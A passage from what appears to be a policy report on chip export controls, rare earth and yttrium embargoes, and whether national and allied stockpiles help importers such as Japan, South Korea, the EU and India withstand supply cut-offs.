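Chinese toolmakers have done better. Naura, a state-backed company, rose from eighth in the world by sales in 2022 to fifth in 2025, and two other Chinese firms were in the top 20, according to ECNS's *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency* (2026). The combined sales in China of five large Japanese suppliers fell 12% in the year to March 2026, according to Wang's *China's chip-equipment push starts to weigh on Japanese suppliers* (2026). Lithography is the exception, and it is also the equipment China has stockpiled most heavily.

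Estimates of China's self-sufficiency in photoresist conflict. Huxiu puts it at over 15% in 2025 for KrF, a less advanced grade than ArF, while an industry association cited by Báo Mới puts it at about 3%. The association's estimate for ArF, under 1%, is believable because Nata, one of the leading Chinese producers, sold just over 20 million yuan of photoresist in 2025, in a market worth 7 billion yuan.

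### Notice, servicing and delay

Samsung shipped 7 million memory stacks in the 29 days between announcement and enforcement. On Epoch AI's assumptions, that was enough for about 560,000 working 910Cs, or some eight months of Huawei's output at the 2025 rate. A rule that took effect on publication would have stopped those shipments, but not the purchases that Chinese companies had already made on rumours of controls.

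Immediate rules also have drawbacks. Exporters have goods in transit and contracts to honour, and a sudden rule is more likely to contain mistakes. Allies also need time to change their laws. Patel and colleagues found that Japan and the Netherlands often matched American tool controls six months late or not at all, and that Chinese companies used the interval to place rush orders. Agreeing privately on a common start date would help more than shortening the American notice period alone.

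A servicing ban can reduce the output of machines a buyer already owns. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft wants to end all exports of immersion scanners to China and to restrict parts and maintenance at advanced fabs, in line with the MATCH Act now before Congress. Scanners need regular replacement parts and specialist engineers, so without them the existing machines would gradually produce less. It is unclear how quickly this would happen, because outsiders don't know how many parts Chinese fabs have stored or how much repair work they can do themselves.

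Supporters of controls answer that buying ahead only delays the effect. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910C chips in 2026 if it had enough high-bandwidth memory, but forecast about 300,000 using Chinese memory alone. The controls also may not have sped up Chinese self-sufficiency much. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out that state support for Chinese toolmakers came before the controls and that China progressed most in sectors without controls.

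The delay argument holds up well for memory, since the stock lasted little more than a year and output of chips with HBM has stopped growing. It is weaker for tools. Patel and colleagues report that CXMT expected Washington to blacklist it and bought years' worth of equipment in 2024. It can use those machines to make the HBM that the ban was meant to deny China. Spare parts would be even easier to buy ahead, because they are small and many keep for years. Members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026, so Chinese fabs have had about eight months' notice to stock up.

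## How do states with reserves fare compared with states without them?

States with reserves seem to have had more time than states without them, but no government's stock is known to have decided whether a country gave in. Company stocks helped most. Japan has received hardly any Chinese yttrium for almost a year, yet its factories are still running and it has not met Beijing's demands. But when China slowed rare earth exports to everyone in 2025, factories stopped in Japan as well as in the European Union, which had no joint reserve.

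| Case | What stopped or slowed | Share from that supplier | Stock | Harm | What the importer gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2010 | Chinese rare earths | 82% | Company inventory, perhaps six to nine months | Disputed | Freed a detained captain within days |
| South Korea, 2019 | Japanese hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and polyimide | 44%, 92% and 94% | Company inventory, weeks to under three months | No known fab closure | Nothing that a shortage explains |
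| South Korea, 2022 | Ukrainian neon | 23% | Company inventory | Much higher prices | Nobody made a demand |
| EU, 2025 | Chinese rare earths and magnets | About 98% of magnets | No joint reserve | Some plants stopped | Nothing known |
| India, 2025 | Chinese rare earths and magnets | Most magnets | No known reserve of magnets | Carmakers cut output | Reported promises about end use |
| Japan, 2026 | Chinese rare earths, gallium and germanium | 66% of rare earth metals | State reserve of secret size, plus company inventory | Higher costs, no known long stoppage | Nothing known |

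### Japan in 2010

On 7 September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coastguard ships near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. Japan detained the captain, and two weeks later Japanese buyers found that Chinese customs had stopped clearing rare earth shipments to Japan.

In a Japanese government survey described in ChinaTalk's *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*, all 31 firms that confirmed trading in rare earths had met obstacles, which is strong evidence of an embargo. Beijing denied ordering one. *Did China really ban rare earth metals exports to Japan*, a commentary from the Australian National University, also questioned whether there had been one, since imports did not fall uniformly across Japanese ports. But uneven imports do not rule out an embargo, because ports go on receiving cargoes that customs cleared earlier.

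Japan bought 82% of its rare earths directly from China in 2010, according to Seaman (2012). The state reserve had begun with seven metals, none of them a rare earth, and seems to have held no rare earths that year either. Companies did have stocks, which one investor in the metals estimated at six to nine months' worth per user at the start of the year. The stoppage lasted nearly two months, according to Ifri's *Rare Earths and the East China Sea* (2012), so a typical user could have covered it from inventory.

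Japan released the captain on 24 September, about three days after the customs trouble began. No well-stocked factory could have run out by then, and China was also applying other pressure, including suspending ministerial contacts and detaining four Japanese citizens. Shipments stayed blocked for weeks after Japan gave in.

Estimates of the damage differ widely. Gholz and Hughes (2021), in *Market Structure and Economic Sanctions*, chose the episode as a case where sanctions seemed especially likely to work, and concluded that Japan adjusted and avoided serious harm. Takeshi Higashifukasawa of the Mizuho Research Institute put the loss at about 0.9% of GDP, according to Reuters' *Corporate Japan’s rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed*. That would be roughly $50 billion, although the entire world market for the metals was worth a few billion dollars a year. His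 figure probably covers more than the two-month stoppage, since China's export quotas were also pushing up prices worldwide.

In 2011, Japan's state minerals agency, JOGMEC, and the trading house Sojitz put $250 million into the Australian producer Lynas to secure new supply. Some glassmakers also replaced cerium in their polishing powders. When the island dispute flared up again in 2012, China did not stop rare earth shipments. Deterrence could explain this, but so could China's recent loss of customers and the complaint it faced at the World Trade Organization.

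Japan's dependence on China later crept back up to around 70%, according to *Lessons from Japan’s efforts to wean itself off Chinese rare earths*. Demand grew faster than the new supply, and firms in competitive consumer markets are unlikely to pay extra for metal from elsewhere.

### China's ban of January 2026

In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's existence. In January China banned exports of dual-use items to Japanese military users, for military purposes, or for anything else that could strengthen Japan's military. Beijing did not list the items, Chavez (2026) noted in *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses*. In February China blacklisted 20 Japanese entities and put another 20 on a watch list, according to Global Times' *Rare-earth export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization'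 nuclear ambitions*.

Civilian buyers were still eligible for licences, but Chinese customs recorded no exports of terbium or dysprosium oxide to Japan from November to May, so these exports had stopped before the ban. Asia Times reported that rare earth exports to Japan fell 51% in the first half of 2026, compared with 16% for all destinations. Japan received no gallium or germanium in January or February and one shipment of gallium in May.

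Exports of yttrium, which protects the walls of etching chambers, show most clearly that China was singling Japan out. China exported 18 tonnes of yttrium oxide to Japan from January to September, down from 887 tonnes a year earlier, while its total exports fell only 26%, to 934 tonnes, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸對日本的釔出口大跌98% 日企憂庫存耗盡影響供應鏈*. This implies that exports to other countries rose from about 375 tonnes to 916. Germany and South Korea both bought more.

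If Japan needed as much yttrium as it had bought in 2025, it had to find about 870 tonnes from storage, recycling, reduced use or other sellers. A 60-day reserve, the standard Japanese target, would have supplied about 195 tonnes and run out around the beginning of March. A 180-day reserve, the target for the riskiest metals, would have lasted only until about the end of June. Companies must therefore have covered much of the gap themselves by drawing down inventory or using less. The gap was smaller if some of the 2025 purchases had gone into storage.

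Nobody outside the government can say how much yttrium the Japanese state holds. JOGMEC lists all rare earths as a single item, according to the Japanese trade site Asiatopro, so even a published target would not show whether the reserve holds the right ones. There are no known releases from the reserve. Asiatopro adds that, until a reform in 2025, JOGMEC planned purchases and releases separately, which slowed emergency releases.

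Japanese companies have reported more concern about export controls than actual damage. Nearly 200 stock exchange filings in May and June mentioned rare earths, and in more than two-thirds of those, companies said that export controls were hurting or could hurt their business. The watchmaker Citizen, which issued one of the warnings, told Reuters that its production was unaffected. Satoru Yoshida of Rakuten Securities attributed the differences between industries to how much companies had stored before the restrictions.

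By October the stocks were running down. Japanese officials told the *Financial Times* that shortages could begin by the end of the year and that efforts to use less yttrium had reached their limit, according to Báo Mới's summary of the report. Two days later, the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, denied that yttrium was about to run out. The officials had reason to overstate the shortage because they wanted American help, and Kihara had reason to understate it because he would not want to show China how long Japan could last.

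Takaichi is not known to have retracted her remark, so Japan has held out much longer than it did in 2010. Its stocks probably helped, but so did domestic politics, because a prime minister would lose more support at home by backing down over Taiwan than by releasing a fishing captain.

Japan has also relied on the United States. In September, American and Japanese officials set up a rapid response group for critical minerals, and the United States has told China that it will not supply jet engines for the C919, China's first home-built large airliner. That threat may help Japan more than another month's supply of yttrium would.

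New supply will come too late to help this winter. Lynas is not due to produce yttrium until 2028, according to *Yttrium's 125-Fold Price Gap Looms Over Trump-Xi Talks In Shenzhen* (Kern, 2026). Japan is considering spending about 300 billion yen (almost $2 billion) over five years to bring up rare earth mud from the seabed near Minamitorishima, a remote Pacific island, according to *Япония направит почти $2 млрд на разработку редкоземельных металлов* (Report, 2026).

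### South Korea in 2019 and 2022

In July 2019, after South Korean courts had ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced labourers, Japan began to require a separate licence for each sale to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride, photoresist, and fluorinated polyimide, a film used in foldable screens. Japan cited doubts about South Korea's own export controls. A licence review could take 90 days.

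SK Hynix had less than three months of stock and, according to press reports, Samsung had a few weeks' supply of some materials. In early 2019, Japan supplied 92% of South Korea's photoresist imports and 94% of its polyimide imports, but only 44% of its hydrogen fluoride imports, according to Korean trade association figures.

Japan approved its first photoresist shipment about five weeks after the rules began and the first hydrogen fluoride gas at the end of August. It did not approve liquid hydrogen fluoride until November. The companies' stocks alone would not have lasted that long, yet no fab is known to have stopped. Samsung bought photoresist from a Japanese company's joint venture in Belgium, and Korean firms such as Soulbrain, which already made hydrogen fluoride, improved their product until chipmakers could use it.

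South Korea's stocks, which would last only weeks, were enough because Japan was delaying sales rather than ending them, and because a local replacement was nearly ready. South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell by more than 80% between 2018 and 2020, and Japanese producers permanently lost much of that business. Photoresist is harder to copy, and South Korea still gets most of its supply from Japan.

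South Korea did not concede at first. It complained to the World Trade Organization and threatened to end an intelligence-sharing pact with Japan. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, after a new South Korean president proposed compensating the victims through a Korean foundation. Supply had been normal for more than three years by then, so a shortage can't explain South Korea's change of position.

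The 2022 neon shortage tested South Korea's supply but not its resistance to political pressure, since no state was using the shortage to demand concessions. The two main Ukrainian purifiers, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, shut down in March. They had made about half the world's chip-grade neon, but South Korea had bought only 23% of its neon from Ukraine in 2021 and most of the rest from China. Its fabs used their inventories and paid many times the old price for new gas. The steelmaker POSCO had started producing neon shortly before the war, and by October SK Hynix was getting about 40% of its neon domestically.

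### Europe and India in 2025

China's licensing rules of April 2025 applied to every country, so they come closest to a controlled comparison between states with and without reserves. The EU gets about 98% of its rare earth magnets from China. On 4 June the European car-parts association, CLEPA, reported that Chinese officials had approved only about a quarter of several hundred licence applications and that several plants and production lines had shut. In July Brussels and Beijing agreed on a faster channel for urgent cases, but the EU Chamber of Commerce in China still counted seven production stoppages among its members in August.

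The EU kept its tariffs on Chinese electric cars and is not known to have made any concession in exchange for magnets. Its losses were small compared with the cost of a trade concession, so it could wait even without a reserve.

Countries with reserves lost production too. Suzuki stopped making the Swift in Japan for about two weeks, and Ford closed its Chicago plant. The IEA reported that some car factories around the world had to cut output or close temporarily. A state stock of oxides or metals could not help a carmaker that was missing a finished motor part. Hyundai did better because it had about a year's supply of its own, Reuters reported that June.

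India was poorer and more exposed than the EU. Maruti Suzuki cut its production plan for its first electric car by about two-thirds for the first half of the financial year. Chinese officials held up Indian licence applications for months and granted licences only after relations between the two governments improved. Indian newspapers reported that Beijing also wanted guarantees that the magnets would not go on to the United States. If so, India gave China some say over its trade with a third country, which the EU is not known to have done.

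### Four positions

Any country is in one of four positions for a given material.

- **A producer with stocks** can refuse to sell and keep its own factories running. China is in this position for gallium and rare earths.
- **A producer without stocks** has the same power to refuse but no protection if its plants stop. Qatar could neither sell nor store its helium in 2026. The United States has plenty of production, but since it sold its reserve it has had no helium of its own to steer towards laboratories.
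- **An importer with stocks** can wait, for as long as it has the right form of the material. Japan is the best example.
- **An importer with neither** relies on company inventory and on the supplier's goodwill. India was in this position for magnets.

| | Gallium | Rare earths | Helium |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Producer, state stock unknown | Producer, state stock unknown | Importer, reserve planned |
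| United States | Importer, no known government stock | Mines ore but imports most magnets; limited government stock | Producer, no government reserve |
| Japan | Importer with a reserve | Importer with a reserve | Importer without a reserve |
| South Korea | Importer with a reserve | Importer with a reserve | Importer without a reserve |
| Taiwan | Importer, company inventory only | Importer, company inventory only | Importer, company inventory only |
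| EU | Importer, no joint reserve | Importer, no joint reserve | Importer, with a private cavern in Germany |
| India | Importer, no known reserve | Mines some ore but imports magnets | Importer, no known reserve |

The table probably makes Taiwan look weaker than it is. TSMC can outbid nearly anyone for these materials, as it can for helium, and a supplier that cut off Taiwan would soon run short of advanced chips. Poorer importers have neither advantage. India's factories are too small a part of the world market for a supplier to need them.

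Japan imports yttrium but is the main producer of photoresist, and it has used that position by slowing photoresist sales to China. This leverage may be a better defence than a larger stockpile because using it doesn't deplete it, although customers may start to look for other suppliers, as South Korean customers did.

### Would allies share?

Sharing helps most when a supplier singles out one country. Suppose *m* allies each hold S in stock and each use D a month, and the supplier cuts off *j* of them while the others import as usual. If they pool everything, the stock lasts

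T = *m*S / (*j*D)

Seven countries with two months of stock each could together supply a single targeted country for 14 months, or three for about four and a half. If the supplier cut off all seven, they would run out after two months, just as they would without pooling. Pooling ought to work best when the supplier targets one country, as China did with Japan in 2026.

Oil is the usual model for strategic stockpiles. Members of the International Energy Agency (IEA) had released oil together five times by January 2026. A release helps other countries even if none of the oil is shipped to them, because selling oil in Texas also lowers the price in Tokyo. Yttrium oxide in an American warehouse helps a Japanese toolmaker only if someone ships it there, and neither Project Vault nor the National Defense Stockpile is set up to do that.

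In June 2026 Takaichi proposed that the G7 countries build up mineral stocks together and coordinate their release, according to Asia News Network's *Japan PM Takaichi seeks stronger supply chains for G7*. In her account of the summit, published by the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, the group agreed to "cooperate on joint stockpiles". The G7 (2026) leaders adopted a weaker declaration, in which each country promises to expand its domestic stockpiling where appropriate. The countries will also exchange methods, data and warnings, and they plan to hold emergency exercises. The declaration does not require any country to release stocks to another, and the annex on the G7's minerals alliance gives the alliance's new platform no authority to make decisions.

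The American-led agreements have the same gap. The framework that Trump and Takaichi signed in October 2025 covers joint stockpiling and rapid supply, but neither government has announced a shared stock. Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on supply chains for AI and chips, has 25 signatories. Taiwan has endorsed its principles without becoming a full signatory. The EU has so far only shortlisted tungsten, rare earths and gallium for its first joint stockpile, according to AsiaOne's *G7 sets up critical minerals alliance, platform to cut reliance on China* (2026).

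Allies may well not share supplies in a crisis. When Arab states embargoed the Netherlands in 1973, Britain and France declined to pool their oil with the Dutch, and the British prime minister pressed oil companies to serve Britain first. The companies spread the shortage among their customers instead. In 2025 India told its state miner to suspend rare earth exports to Japan and keep the material at home. Ontario's premier threatened in 2026 to cut off critical minerals to the United States after Washington put 50% tariffs on Canadian goods.

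Supporters of joint stocks can answer that these governments had made no firm commitment to share, and that a treaty with fixed shares would be harder to break. The allies could also store part of the stock in the country most at risk, which could then use it without an ally's permission. Somebody would still have to pay for metal held in another country, and Washington may not accept that while its own industry is short.

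Germany and South Korea are not known to have passed on any yttrium to Japan in 2026, though both received more of it from China. China's January ban gives them a reason not to, because China threatens to prosecute anyone in a third country who transfers Chinese dual-use items to Japanese users in breach of the ban. An ally that shared Chinese metal might also lose its own supply. Sharing metal from outside China would carry less risk, but very little of it will be available for a joint stockpile before 2028.
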